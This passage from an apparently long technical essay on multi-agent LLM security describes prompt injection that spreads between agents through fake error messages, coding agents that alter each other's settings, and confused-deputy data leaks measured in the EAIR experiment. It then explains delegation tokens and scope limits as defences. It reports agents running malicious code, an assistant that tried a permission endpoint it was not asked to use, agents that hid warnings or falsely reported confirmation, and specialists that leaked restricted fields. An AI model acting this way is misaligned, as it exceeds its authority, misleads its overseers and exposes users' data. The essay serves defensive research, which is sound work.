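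A smaller test by Lupinacci and colleagues partly supports this reading. They gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. Users and documents could still get malicious commands through it, but another agent could not, because the receiving model extracted the address and dropped everything else. When the tool wrapped a program that can launch other programs, all three models ran the attack even when the request came from another agent. A narrow tool can therefore make a call between agents safer than a direct request, but only if the software behind it is also narrow.

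Work from 2026 confirms that newer models respond to who a sender appears to be, but the findings don't all fit a simple rule such as "models obey authority". *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents with a lower assigned status complied more often with unsafe requests from an agent of higher status. In the *ClawSafety* (2026) tests, however, agents trusted a colleague in operations more than a superior. The paper's explanation is that agents judge whether a sender in that role would plausibly make the request.

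Labels can also affect which agent gets the work. In one run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for more disk space. The orchestrator, running on MiniMax-M3, handed the entire job to a sub-agent that was labeled as a frontier model but ran on an older MiniMax model. The sub-agent ran a cleaning script that contained hidden destructive commands. The script deleted a software cache and reported that it had recovered 476 MB, and the orchestrator accepted this report without asking another agent to check it. The loss was minor, but the orchestrator had no better reason to trust the sub-agent than its displayed name.

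### Hijacked multi-agent systems

The peer-trust experiment concerned one model's response to one request. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examined whole systems built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A user asks the system to open a file or web page, which contains a fake error message claiming that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent reports the error. The orchestrator, trying to complete the user's task, then tells the code-running agent to run the file.

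Attacks through a web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator. Three older prompt injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same frameworks. When a user directly asked systems using GPT-4o to run malicious code, they refused 72% of the time and never completed the attack. But they ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework, when the request arrived as an error message on a web page.

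Sometimes one agent noticed the danger, but the others proceeded anyway. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the malicious code but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded, and the orchestrator ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent then wrote one and added a comment warning against executing it, but the agent responsible for running code executed it.

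Triedman and colleagues used models from 2024 and mostly default settings, so their percentages are weak evidence about current products. The attack may still spread the same way in newer systems, because an orchestrator needs error reports from other agents. Hostile content can also spread much further than it did in these tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single altered image spread from one agent to more than a million others. The attacker needed no access to the channels between them, because each agent passed the attack on in its normal messages.

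### Coding agents that change each other's settings

Two agents can affect each other without exchanging a message. Many developers use several coding agents on the same project, for instance to have one check another's work. Each agent reads settings and instructions from files, often in the project folder, where the other agents can also write files.

In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Johann Rehberger described an attack in which hostile text takes control of GitHub Copilot, which then alters the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads those settings and runs the attacker's program. Willison (2025) pointed out that vendors had by then restricted agents from changing their own settings, and that adding a second agent to the project undid that protection. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did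 not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix.

*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) later found the same weakness between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own security settings but was willing to weaken the other's. When Kaplan put the instructions for both agents in one file, they tended to recognise an attack, but they went ahead when each could see only the part directed at the other. Codex's sandbox protected Codex's own settings but treated Claude Code's as ordinary project files.

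Authentication does not prevent this attack, because the developer starts the second agent and the agent reads its usual settings file. The attack misuses the developer's own authority, which both agents have when they edit the project. A company can move the security settings for both tools out of the project folder to a place where changes inside the project can't override them. Neither tool does this by default, and someone has to set it up for each agent separately. Kaplan's tests, like Rehberger's, show that the attack is possible but do not measure how often it works.

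### Prompt injection with an extra step

A sceptic could reply that nearly all of this is ordinary prompt injection, and that the extra agent only adds a step. AppOmni itself calls the ServiceNow relay "second-order prompt injection". In Paul and Nandy's tests, hostile text succeeded more often in a tool's output (43%) than in a message from another agent (31%). The comparison Triedman and colleagues draw with older attacks is also weaker than it looks. A false error message is itself planted text, and it may have succeeded more often partly because it was better written than the older templates.

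Most of these attacks would stop working if models became immune to hostile text, though the forged sender at ServiceNow would remain because that flaw did not depend on deceiving a model. But immunity is a distant prospect, and meanwhile delegating to a second agent makes the attack harder to detect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how, when a main agent gives work to a sub-agent, the host program may present the main agent's text as a message from the user, with no record of where the text came from. The sub-agent then follows an attacker's words because its rules rank users above web pages. A separate reviewer, which could approve or block actions, classified the resulting action as risky but allowed it because the history it received seemed to show that the user had authorised it. In an attack on a single agent, the hostile text usually keeps its label as a tool's output, which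 gives the model and the reviewer a clue to its origin.

The usual way of measuring a model's resistance can also miss attacks that use this extra step. Benchmarks for prompt injection generally count how often a model obeys hostile text. The file-reading agent in the hijacking experiments didn't have to obey anything, because it could do its part by accurately reporting the error message it had found. GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model would include hostile text in an accurate report to an agent with more authority.

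Prompt injection is largely the cause of these attacks, but labelling them ordinary prompt injection encourages the wrong precautions. A company that saw only ordinary prompt injection might test each agent separately and authenticate the messages between them. In Google's repository, the agent that sorted issues could have passed a test of the damage it could do alone, and its request to the code-fixing agent did come from the account that the check trusted.

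## Implicit delegation and how it escapes authorisation checks

The check in Google's repository could identify a trusted account, but it could not verify whether that account was allowed to request a code fix on behalf of a stranger, a permission that was only implied.

### A definition

Delegation is explicit if a machine can consult a record, before the action, of who may do what, for whom and until when. It is implicit if all of the following hold:

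1. A principal acts for somebody else rather than for itself.
2. The action depends on authority that the acting principal holds or has borrowed.
3. The only evidence that it may use this authority for that party is an instruction, a shared session or its place in a workflow.

A log written after the call, showing which agent called which, doesn't make a delegation explicit, because no authorisation check could have used it to refuse the call.

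An explicit delegation can still be very broad, so Surapani and colleagues ask separately whether it is scoped, meaning that it limits the resources, actions, time or purpose. A signed statement that the assistant may do everything Ana may do is explicit but nearly unlimited. An instruction typed to a model, such as "Read this page and no others", is scoped but implicit, because the limit exists only as text that the model may or may not follow. Surapani and colleagues recommend that agents move towards delegation that is both explicit and scoped.

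Some writers define delegation more narrowly. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a right to delegate as revocable, limited in scope and exercised in the account holder's name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability along with the task. Both definitions describe good delegation well, but much of what agents do would meet neither. Ana can't revoke the finance agent's permission to act for her, because nobody granted it, and nobody has decided who is accountable for a leaked name. The broader definition covers such cases.

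### Impersonation, credential sharing and forwarding

Implicit delegation is easy to confuse with impersonation. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, separates delegation from impersonation by whether the receiving service can tell the agent and the user apart. An agent that impersonates Ana is indistinguishable from her, within the limits of its token. If Ana delegates to the agent instead, it keeps its own identity and is identified to the service as her representative.

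An agent can impersonate a user explicitly or implicitly. In an explicit case, an authorisation server could issue the agent a one-minute token in Ana's name for a single service and record that it did. If the agent instead uses Ana's logged-in browser, the impersonation is implicit and there is no record of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often work this way and that outside services can't detect it.

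Sharing a credential lets someone act but doesn't establish on whose behalf. Forwarding a message uses only the authority to deliver it. An email server that relays Ana's question to a colleague delegates nothing, because the colleague can see that Ana is asking and decides what to tell her. Ana's assistant does more than relay her question, because the finance agent responds to the assistant as an approved caller and may receive no information about Ana.

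| Arrangement | Whom the receiving service sees | Record of whom the action is for |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit delegation | The agent, acting for Ana | Yes |
| Implicit delegation | Usually just the agent | No |
| Impersonation | Ana | Sometimes, at the server that issued the token |
| Credential sharing | The owner of the credential | No |
| Forwarding | Ana | Unnecessary, since the message names her |

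### Hard cases

A question can delegate implicitly even though it doesn't tell anyone to do anything. Suppose the assistant asks the finance agent which region sold the most. If the finance agent answers from a published report, it uses no special authority and there is nothing to check. If it opens the sales records to find out, it has used its own access on the assistant's behalf, which is implicit delegation. The assistant receives a sentence either way, so it can't tell which happened. A rule that covered commands but exempted questions would miss a common way for restricted information to leak.

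Information can also flow from the agent that asks for help to the agent that provides it. An O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a delegation protocol, describes an analyst's assistant that has access to customer transactions and asks a second agent to summarise them. The second agent then handles records that no policy allowed it to see, which the article calls a "ghost permission". This is also implicit delegation, because the assistant has shared its read access.

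A sub-agent that starts inside its parent's session has access to everything the parent is logged in to. The services it contacts identify it as the parent or the parent's user, so this is impersonation. It is also implicit delegation, because only the sub-agent's place in the workflow suggests that it may use the session. Surapani and colleagues give the example that permission to read one page should not let a browser agent submit forms, but an agent in an inherited session can submit them.

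Companies often give several agents one service account, an account that belongs to software rather than to a person. The logs then show the same name whichever agent acted. Sharing credentials this way isn't delegation by itself. An agent that uses the account for a nightly backup acts for the company, presumably under a decision that somebody recorded. If the same agent uses the account to fetch a file for Ana, that is implicit delegation, even though the account and the call may look identical. A reviewer therefore can't find implicit delegation by reading a list of accounts and their permissions.

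The hardest case comes from Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, in which a product developer describes testing an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Without being told to, the assistant skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint, where the application accepts changes to people's access rights.

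The tester had delegated the task of filing a request. Presumably the tester had no power to grant access and so could not have delegated that. If so, the attempt falls outside any delegation, implicit or explicit, and the definition should not stretch to cover everything an agent does while trying to help. But without a record of what the tester had allowed, someone could argue that mentioning the deadline meant "do whatever it takes". The remedy in the Biometric Update article avoids this argument because the application recognises the assistant as the caller and refuses the change, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning prompted the call.

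### How every check can pass

Customers' names can reach Ana if six things are true:

1. Ana may use the assistant but may not see customers' names.
2. The finance agent checks the credential of its caller, the assistant, which may send it requests.
3. The finance agent reads the database with its own credential, which covers names.
4. The assistant's message doesn't state that the request is Ana's or what she may see.
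5. Nothing between the finance agent and Ana compares the reply with her limits.
6. The finance agent's model sometimes includes names in a reply that doesn't need them.

Every check then passes, and Ana sometimes receives names. Each check is correct about the credential it examines, but neither credential is Ana's.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the core of this as a condition. Let *R* be the set of pairs (party, resource) where the party may use the resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user, and (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not. In Ana's case, (finance agent, names) is in *R* but (Ana, names) is not.

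An enforcement point could easily test this condition if it had the user's identity, but premise 4 rules that out. The condition is also too strict when applied to everything the agent reads, because the finance agent has to read individual sales to total them. It gives the right answer when applied to what the finance agent returns.

Most proposed remedies work by making one of the premises false.

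| Remedy | Premise it denies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the assistant more strongly | None | The request really does come from the assistant |
| Give the finance agent only ready-made totals | 3 | Its other tasks may need full records |
| Make the finance agent use Ana's permissions | 3 | It could not add up sales that she may not see |
| Attach Ana's identity and limits to the request | 4 | Something at the receiving end has to understand and apply them |
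| Check the reply before it reaches Ana | 5 | Software has to recognise a name in any form, including a label in an image |
| Train or instruct the finance agent to be discreet | 6 | The model will not always comply |

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a system in which neither premise 4 nor premise 5 holds. Software outside the model turns the user's authorisation into a grant that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data and where the data may go. It then checks every operation that would move data, such as an upload, an email or a request to another agent.

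Another common suggestion is to ask a person to approve the call, which Surapani and colleagues recommend for high-risk actions. Here, whoever is responsible for the sales data would have to approve it, because Ana, the person at hand, can't authorise her own access to customers' names. For object-level decisions like this one, Surapani and colleagues consider the service that holds the data better placed to decide, because it can evaluate both the agent and the user.

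The company can adopt any of these remedies for its own agents, but it has fewer options once the charting service is involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation has full control only where it governs every agent in the system. The company can decide what its finance agent sends, but it can't make another firm's agent respect Ana's limits without that firm's cooperation.

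### The EAIR delegation experiment

Premise 6 is a claim about how models behave. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame, tested a close equivalent. They built small simulated workplaces in which agents do office work. One of these workplaces closely resembles Ana's situation.

In the experiment, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question, for example about a project's budget. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist can retrieve the full record, including four fields that the employee is not allowed to see. The specialist replies to the assistant, which answers the employee. The employee never asks for anything private, and there is no prompt injection.

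Ma and colleagues could vary six features of this workplace, and they set five of them to make a leak likely:

- The request did not carry the employee's identity or permissions.
- The specialist's instructions encouraged it to trust the assistant as a colleague.
- Its instructions also favoured complete answers over need-to-know ones.
- The tool that retrieved the record did not restrict any fields.
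- The private fields were relevant to the question.

The sixth feature was a safeguard, and they left it on. It gave the specialist a tool to send a question to the agent that had called it. The reply contained the employee's verified identity and the fields the employee could see.

They ran the experiment nine times with each of ten models. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs, or 78%. The specialist disclosed it to the assistant in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of those. The assistant therefore added almost no protection, and the three runs in which it did not pass the information on all involved one model in one department.

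Specialists used the question tool eight times, in only six runs. Each time, they had already read the record and asked about business matters, such as which fiscal year applied. No specialist asked who wanted the information or what that person was allowed to see. The tool's answers included those details anyway, but no specialist used them to withhold anything.

The tool's description mentioned only sending a question to a colleague, so the models had little reason to expect it to return information about permissions. This partly excuses them for not asking, but not for ignoring the answer. Six runs are too few to establish how often they would ignore it.

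None of the 30 HR answers disclosed a colleague's pay, but 21 disclosed a performance rating, and 21 disclosed whether the colleague was on a watch list or performance plan. In security, 27 of 30 answers disclosed the restricted status of an incident. The models seem to have treated pay as private in general, without working out what this employee was allowed to see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of a user who asks for all employees' salaries. A company that tested its agents with that request might wrongly conclude that they respect permissions.

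The models differed widely in how often they leaked. DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 leaked in all nine runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 in eight, GPT-5.6 Terra in six, and GPT-5.5 in three. Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the ten, leaked only once, but that may not mean it is better at withholding information, because a model that handles the record badly also has fewer chances to leak it. In one of its HR runs, the specialist's reply was a broken fragment of data, and the assistant then falsely told the employee that HR had confirmed a staffing change.

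Ma and colleagues then fixed the workplace by sending the employee's permissions with each request. Each call to the specialist had to include the employee's identity, the subject of the question and the list of fields the employee could see. Software outside the model took the correct values from the session and the company's policy, and it rejected any call missing this information. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee.

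This result supports denying premise 4, but with 0 of 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. All 20 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the ten models in the main experiment, so the figures before and after the repair come from different models. The repair also instructed the specialist to return only what the employee could see, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the permissions and how much from that instruction, which a model could still disobey.

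The repaired system may also have been less useful than it appeared. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as responsive if it contained at least one task-related keyword, and all 20 answers did. In the run they describe in detail, the software rejected three calls to the specialist because they lacked the required fields. The assistant then looked in the public directory and reported that the budget allocation was pending. This answer was safe and fairly helpful, but the specialist never had to separate permitted from restricted information.

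The 78% disclosure rate comes from nine invented tasks in a workplace that the researchers made vulnerable on purpose, so it does not estimate how often real companies leak data. None of the ten models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI's GPT-6 generation. A separate language model judged what counted as a disclosure. An exact search for marked strings in the restricted fields found only 32 cases, because the agents often paraphrased. Another search, for telltale phrases, found 64 of the 70 cases judged to be disclosures and flagged none of the other 20 runs, which suggests that the judgements were broadly right.

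Ma and colleagues found a similar failure in records of agent tasks that other researchers had collected. One agent needed an access token for a single service, but an agent with wider access looked up the passwords for every account instead. Passwords for nine services entered the task's working record, where they stayed after the agents had obtained the right token.

### From a goal to a permission

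Ma and colleagues could supply a list of permitted fields because they had designed the task. Ana's request, "Make a chart of third-quarter sales by region", comes with no such list. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a machine-checkable record that would state the limits of a task, but Ana's request contains very little of what her envelope would need to state.

| Part of the envelope | What Ana's sentence supplies | Where the rest would come from |
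|---|---|---|
| Operations | Make a chart | The workflow, which reads sales, adds them up and has the result drawn |
| Objects | Third-quarter sales by region | Company policy, which allows her totals but not names |
| Recipients | Nothing | Her login, and a company rule about outside services |
| Time window | Nothing | A default expiry, or the delivery of the chart |
| Depth of delegation | Nothing | A company rule on whether the charting service may pass the work on |

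Much of the missing information already exists in the company's systems, so a model doesn't have to guess it. In the Biometric Update article, an employee called Emily asks for access to a dashboard. "Get me access" describes an outcome, so the workflow fills in the details. It takes her identity from her login, looks up the dashboard in a catalogue of dashboards she is allowed to know about, and asks her to choose if two match. Once she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access.

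This works because a request for access has a standard form that developers can program in advance. An instruction like "Triage these tickets", which Surapani and colleagues discuss, is harder to anticipate because one ticket may require reading a customer's file and another may require issuing a refund. They describe PAuth, a system that derives narrow permissions from pieces of a task description, but they warn that the pieces can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could include requests for more than the user intended. If the model that reads the tickets also writes the permissions, a hostile ticket can influence the permissions as well as how the model handles the tickets. It would be safer to fix the permissions before the model reads anything outsiders wrote, but at that stage nobody knows what the tickets will require.

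*Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that resources are easier to limit than actions. A company can readily restrict an agent to certain tables and columns, but this does not control what the agent does with the data. In an example from O'Reilly, an agent reads a report on a bank's available cash, either to summarise it for the chief financial officer or to send selected figures to an outside charting service. Both uses involve the same agent, report and read permission, but the company might well allow only the first.

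Writing the limits into the message in ordinary language ("this is for Ana, who may not see names") would be better than nothing, but agents often summarise a request before passing it on, and summaries tend to lose qualifications. In another EAIR experiment, an agent summarised a meeting at which a finance manager had tentatively supported a discount. Of 146 summaries, 137 left out that the support was tentative, although almost all of the facts about the scope of the deal survived later handoffs. "May not see names" is a similar qualification, and if it is lost at the first handoff, the next agent cannot know that it existed.

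### Whether explicit grants would defeat the purpose

People use agents so that they don't have to spell everything out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) that anyone who gives an agent a task unavoidably also gives it discretion, because a short instruction can't define how to do the work. If Ana had to list every record, recipient and expiry date, she might as well make the chart herself. The paper paraphrases one user's complaint that watching over an agent took several times longer than doing the job.

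Mittal and colleagues studied 163,487 Reddit posts and found 276 cases in which users described agents that took consequential actions without asking, and 81 in which agents asked needlessly. Another 42 cases involved agents that created unnecessary sub-agents or gave them excessive permissions. These numbers don't show which problem is more common, since people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures that participants had met most often bore almost no relation to those most common on Reddit. But the complaints do show that asking more often has drawbacks.

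The objection is right about permission requests, but an explicit grant doesn't require one. In the repaired EAIR workplace, the software took the permissions from the employee's session and the company's existing policy, so the employee did not have to approve or specify anything. Ana's company could do the same, since it has already decided that she may see totals but not names. She would type the same sentence as before. The engineers who connect the agents would have to do the work, and the company would have to keep its policies accurate.

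A related objection is that people delegate implicitly all the time. A manager says "ask finance for the numbers" without drawing up a formal grant of authority. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) replies that human delegation depends on institutions that software agents lack. An employee who hands over a confidential file is responsible for doing so, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has designed the system that way. People also delegate at a pace that reviewers can follow. They usually sound hesitant when they are unsure, while a model sounds much the same whether or not it has good grounds for its answer. The paper doesn't claim that human delegation is safe, and helpful colleagues have leaked plenty of confidential files. Still, a finance clerk would probably know that Ana works in sales, and might wonder why she needed customers' names.

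Explicit grants are hardest to specify when the work is open-ended. An agent that has to find out why sales fell can't know at the start whether it will need delivery records, customer complaints or competitors' prices. A grant that covered every possibility would limit very little, and a narrow one would make the agent keep asking for more. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read whatever its user may read, and to require a further grant only when it needs something else or wants to send data outside the company. How often that would interrupt the work depends on how well the company's existing permissions fit the jobs people do. If the database stores only individual sales, which Ana may not read, her agent would need a further grant even to calculate a regional total.

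## Narrowing authority at each step, and what narrowing cannot prevent

A grant for Ana's chart has to pass through the assistant before it reaches the finance agent. If the assistant could widen the grant, the company's care in drafting it would be wasted. Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds. Where a system enforces it, each agent in a chain can remove permissions from a grant but cannot add any, so an attacker who takes over the last agent gains only the permissions left in the grant.

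This works only if the finance agent acts under the grant it receives. If it keeps opening the database with its own credential, as in the original version of Ana's chain, narrowing the assistant's grant changes nothing.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Each restriction is a caveat, a condition that a request must satisfy, such as "read only" or "before 5 pm". The service checks every caveat when it receives the token, so adding one can only reduce what the token permits.

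A chained signature stops holders from deleting caveats. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work back from the value to the key. Suppose the sales database has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon for Ana's session:

1. The database computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token identifier) and issues the token with *s*₀ as its signature.
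2. The software that handles Ana's session appends "totals only", computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "totals only") and replaces *s*₀ with *s*₁.
3. The assistant's host program appends "third quarter only", computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "third quarter only") and replaces *s*₁ with *s*₂.

The finance agent receives the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂. It can add a third caveat in the same way, using *s*₂ as the key. To remove "third quarter only", the agent would need *s*₁, which the token no longer contains and the agent can't calculate from *s*₂. If the agent deletes the caveat anyway, the database repeats the calculation from *K*, gets a different signature and rejects the token.

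The chain limits the recipient but not the giver. The assistant's program may have kept *s*₁ and therefore the broader token, so an attacker who controls both agents has everything the assistant had.

Caveats can also restrict who uses a token. If a caveat allows only the finance agent to present the token, the assistant can carry it but can't use it. Other caveats require evidence from a third party. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, an online forum gives a user access to a stored file only if a separate login service confirms that the user is Bob. The storage service needs no direct relationship with the login service and never receives Bob's name.

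The main weakness of the HMAC design is that only the issuing service can verify a token, because verification requires *K* and anyone who has *K* can also forge tokens. This is acceptable for one company's database but awkward when another company has to check the token.

### Biscuit tokens

Biscuit is a later token design that replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, which a signer makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A token consists of blocks. The issuer signs the first block, which sets out the holder's rights and contains a new public key. The private key that matches this new public key is sent with the token.

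To add a restriction, the holder generates a new key pair, writes a block containing the restriction and the new public key, and signs it with the private key that came with the token. The holder then passes the token on with the new private key in place of the old one. The reference implementation (Couprie and other contributors, 2019) generates these keys automatically. A recipient can't remove the last block, because the shortened token would need the old private key, which the previous holder left out. A holder can also seal a token by replacing the private key with a final signature, after which nobody can add to it.

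Because blocks contain logical statements, a holder might try to add a right instead of a restriction. In the specification's example, a token grants the right to read one file, and its holder appends a block asserting a right to read a second. A request for the second file still fails because, by default, the service's check ignores rights that appear only in later blocks.

Any service that knows the issuer's public key can verify a Biscuit token, so Biscuit suits delegation chains that cross company boundaries. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts Biscuit as an open-source project. According to *AIP* (2026), the delegation tokens that Google DeepMind proposed for agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation* are based on macaroons.

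Neither design determines which permissions to remove. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, pass macaroons between agents. An orchestrator limits a macaroon to one project area, and a manager agent then limits it to reading. They note that macaroons prevent agents from gaining privileges but can't establish which privileges a request needs. Their system therefore compares the user's request with all the available privileges before any agent runs, and writes the closest matches into the first macaroon. In their tests, it retrieved a perfect set about 90% of the time. If it misses a privilege the task needs, no later agent can add it.

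An initial grant that is too broad can let more attacks succeed. *DelegateGuard* reports that 30 of 45 attacks succeeded after one unnecessary outside destination was added to an otherwise correct grant, compared with none before. The enforcement software was the same in both tests.

### Scopes as sets

A macaroon's holder can narrow it or pass it on unchanged, and an attacker who has hijacked an agent has no reason to narrow it. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga therefore assigns the narrowing to a gateway outside the agents. The gateway holds a signed record of the session's authority and computes a narrower scope at each handoff.

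A scope is a list of four sets, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* contains the permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action and *D* the permitted classes of data. *X* contains pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session, whichever agents perform them. Two scopes join according to this rule:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

At each handoff, the gateway combines the caller's current scope with the scope the company has set for the receiving agent's role. The first three parts of a scope are permissions, so the result keeps only what both scopes allow. The last part lists prohibitions, so the result keeps every prohibition from either scope.

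For Ana's chart, suppose that the database offers ready-made totals and that the company has approved the charting service for internal figures.

| Part of the scope | Ana's grant | Assistant's role | Finance agent's role | What the finance agent may do for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Totals, calendar, charting service | Totals, charting service | Totals, sales records, charting service | Totals, charting service |
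| Actions | Read totals, edit calendar, send outside | Read totals, send outside | Read totals, read records, send outside | Read totals, send outside |
| Data classes | Internal | Public, internal | Internal, confidential | Internal |
| Forbidden pairs | None | None | Read records + send outside | Read records + send outside |

The finance agent's role includes the sales records, but Ana's grant does not, so the agent can't open them while working for her. It can still open them for someone whose grant includes them.

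Under this rule, an intermediary must have every permission that the agents below it will need. The assistant therefore needs totals in its role, even though it couldn't read sales data at all in the original chain. Otherwise, the first join would remove totals from the scope before the finance agent received it. A macaroon that only the finance agent may present avoids this problem.

The forbidden pair has no effect on Ana's request because her scope no longer includes reading records. It would affect a request from a sales director who is allowed to see customers' names. The finance agent could read the records for the director, but the gateway would then block anything sent to the charting service for the rest of that session, even a harmless total. To permit the total, someone would have to divide the action types more finely, for example by separating "send figures" from "send records",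 and find software that can tell them apart.

### A risk budget for the chart

A scope limits which things an agent may use but not how much it does with them. Muruaga adds a session budget that covers, among other things, delegation depth, irreversible actions and computing cost. The budget also includes a running total of risk. The company scores each resource from 0 to 1, with default weights of 40% for breadth of impact, 40% for irreversibility and 20% for sensitivity. In the paper's sample scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72 and an email to an outside address 0.78. By default, an agent's ceiling is 70% of its caller's.

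Suppose Ana's session has a ceiling of 1.00, reading a total uses 0.10 and calling the charting service uses 0.25. The ceiling is then 0.70 for the assistant and 0.49 for the finance agent. The assistant first looks up last quarter's total, which uses 0.10. That amount also counts against the finance agent's ceiling, so the finance agent starts with 0.39. It reads the new total, leaving 0.29, and calls the charting service, leaving 0.04, so a second chart would need another grant.

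These scores are judgement calls, and the defaults can be stricter than they look. With a session ceiling of 1.00, no agent could send an outside email, which requires 0.78, because even the assistant has only 0.70. A company that wanted its assistant to send email would need to set the ceiling to at least 1.12.

### Why reach cannot grow along the chain

Muruaga proves that handing work down a chain never increases the set of resources an agent can reach. Let *R*ᵢ be the resources in agent *i*'s scope, *b*ᵢ its ceiling and *u*ᵢ the risk already used. Its reach is every resource in *R*ᵢ whose score is at most *b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ. The proof compares this agent with its caller, agent *i* − 1:

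1. *R*ᵢ is a subset of *R*ᵢ₋₁, because an intersection can't add anything.
2. *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₋₁, because ceilings never rise along the chain.
3. *u*ᵢ ≥ *u*ᵢ₋₁, because each agent inherits its caller's spending.
4. So *b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₋₁ − *u*ᵢ₋₁, and the caller could also reach any resource that agent *i* can reach.

Repeating the comparison for each handoff extends the result back to Ana. The theorem doesn't require reach to shrink, so a company that gave every role the same broad scope and ceiling would satisfy it without limiting much. The theorem also depends on the third step, because a finance agent that started with an unspent budget could reach resources that the assistant no longer could, despite its smaller scope.

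### Parallel sub-agents

The proof covers a single chain of agents, but an orchestrator often starts several sub-agents at once. Suppose Ana wants charts for three regions, and the assistant starts three copies of the finance agent. Each copy inherits a ceiling of 0.49 with 0.10 already used, then uses another 0.35 on its total and its chart. That brings each copy to 0.45, which is under its ceiling and consistent with the theorem. But the assistant and the three copies together use 1.15, which exceeds the ceiling for Ana's whole session.

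The copies therefore need to draw on a common budget. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, reserves a sub-agent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget and also deducts everything the sub-agent spends from the parent's budget. Under that rule, the assistant has 0.60 left after its lookup and can reserve 0.35 for the first chart. The remaining 0.25 is too little for a second chart.

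A common budget can still fail if two agents check it simultaneously. With 0.29 left, two copies might each request a charting call at 0.25. If both are approved, the session exceeds its budget by 0.21. The gateway has to serialise these requests, checking and deducting for one agent before it considers the next. Muruaga specifies that the gateway deduct risk in a single indivisible step before an action, and requires serialised checks for forbidden pairs too. Otherwise one agent could read records while another sent data outside, and the other's action would not yet be in the session's history when each was checked.

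Serialising makes agents wait for one another, but the delay is probably small inside one company. The checks in Muruaga's own software took less than a third of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle laptop-class processor. That figure excludes network delays, which would matter more if agents in several places shared a gateway.

### Tests with inserted attacks

Muruaga also proves that forbidden pairs work if the gateway handles actions one at a time and *X* contains, for each outcome the company wants to prevent, at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. To reach a forbidden outcome, an agent would have to perform the second action of a listed pair after the first, but the gateway would find the first in the session's history and refuse the second. Listing the right pairs is difficult.

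Most tests of agent security measure how well the model resists an attack together with how well the surrounding software contains it. Muruaga separated the two by assuming the model had already failed. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work, banking, travel booking and workplace messaging while attackers try to divert them. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the exact call the attacker wanted. Muruaga ran 609 combinations of user task and attack this way, with and without the gateway's checks. A second benchmark, InjecAgent, supplied 1,054 prepared cases in which the software only had to decide whether to refuse the attacker's call.

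| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

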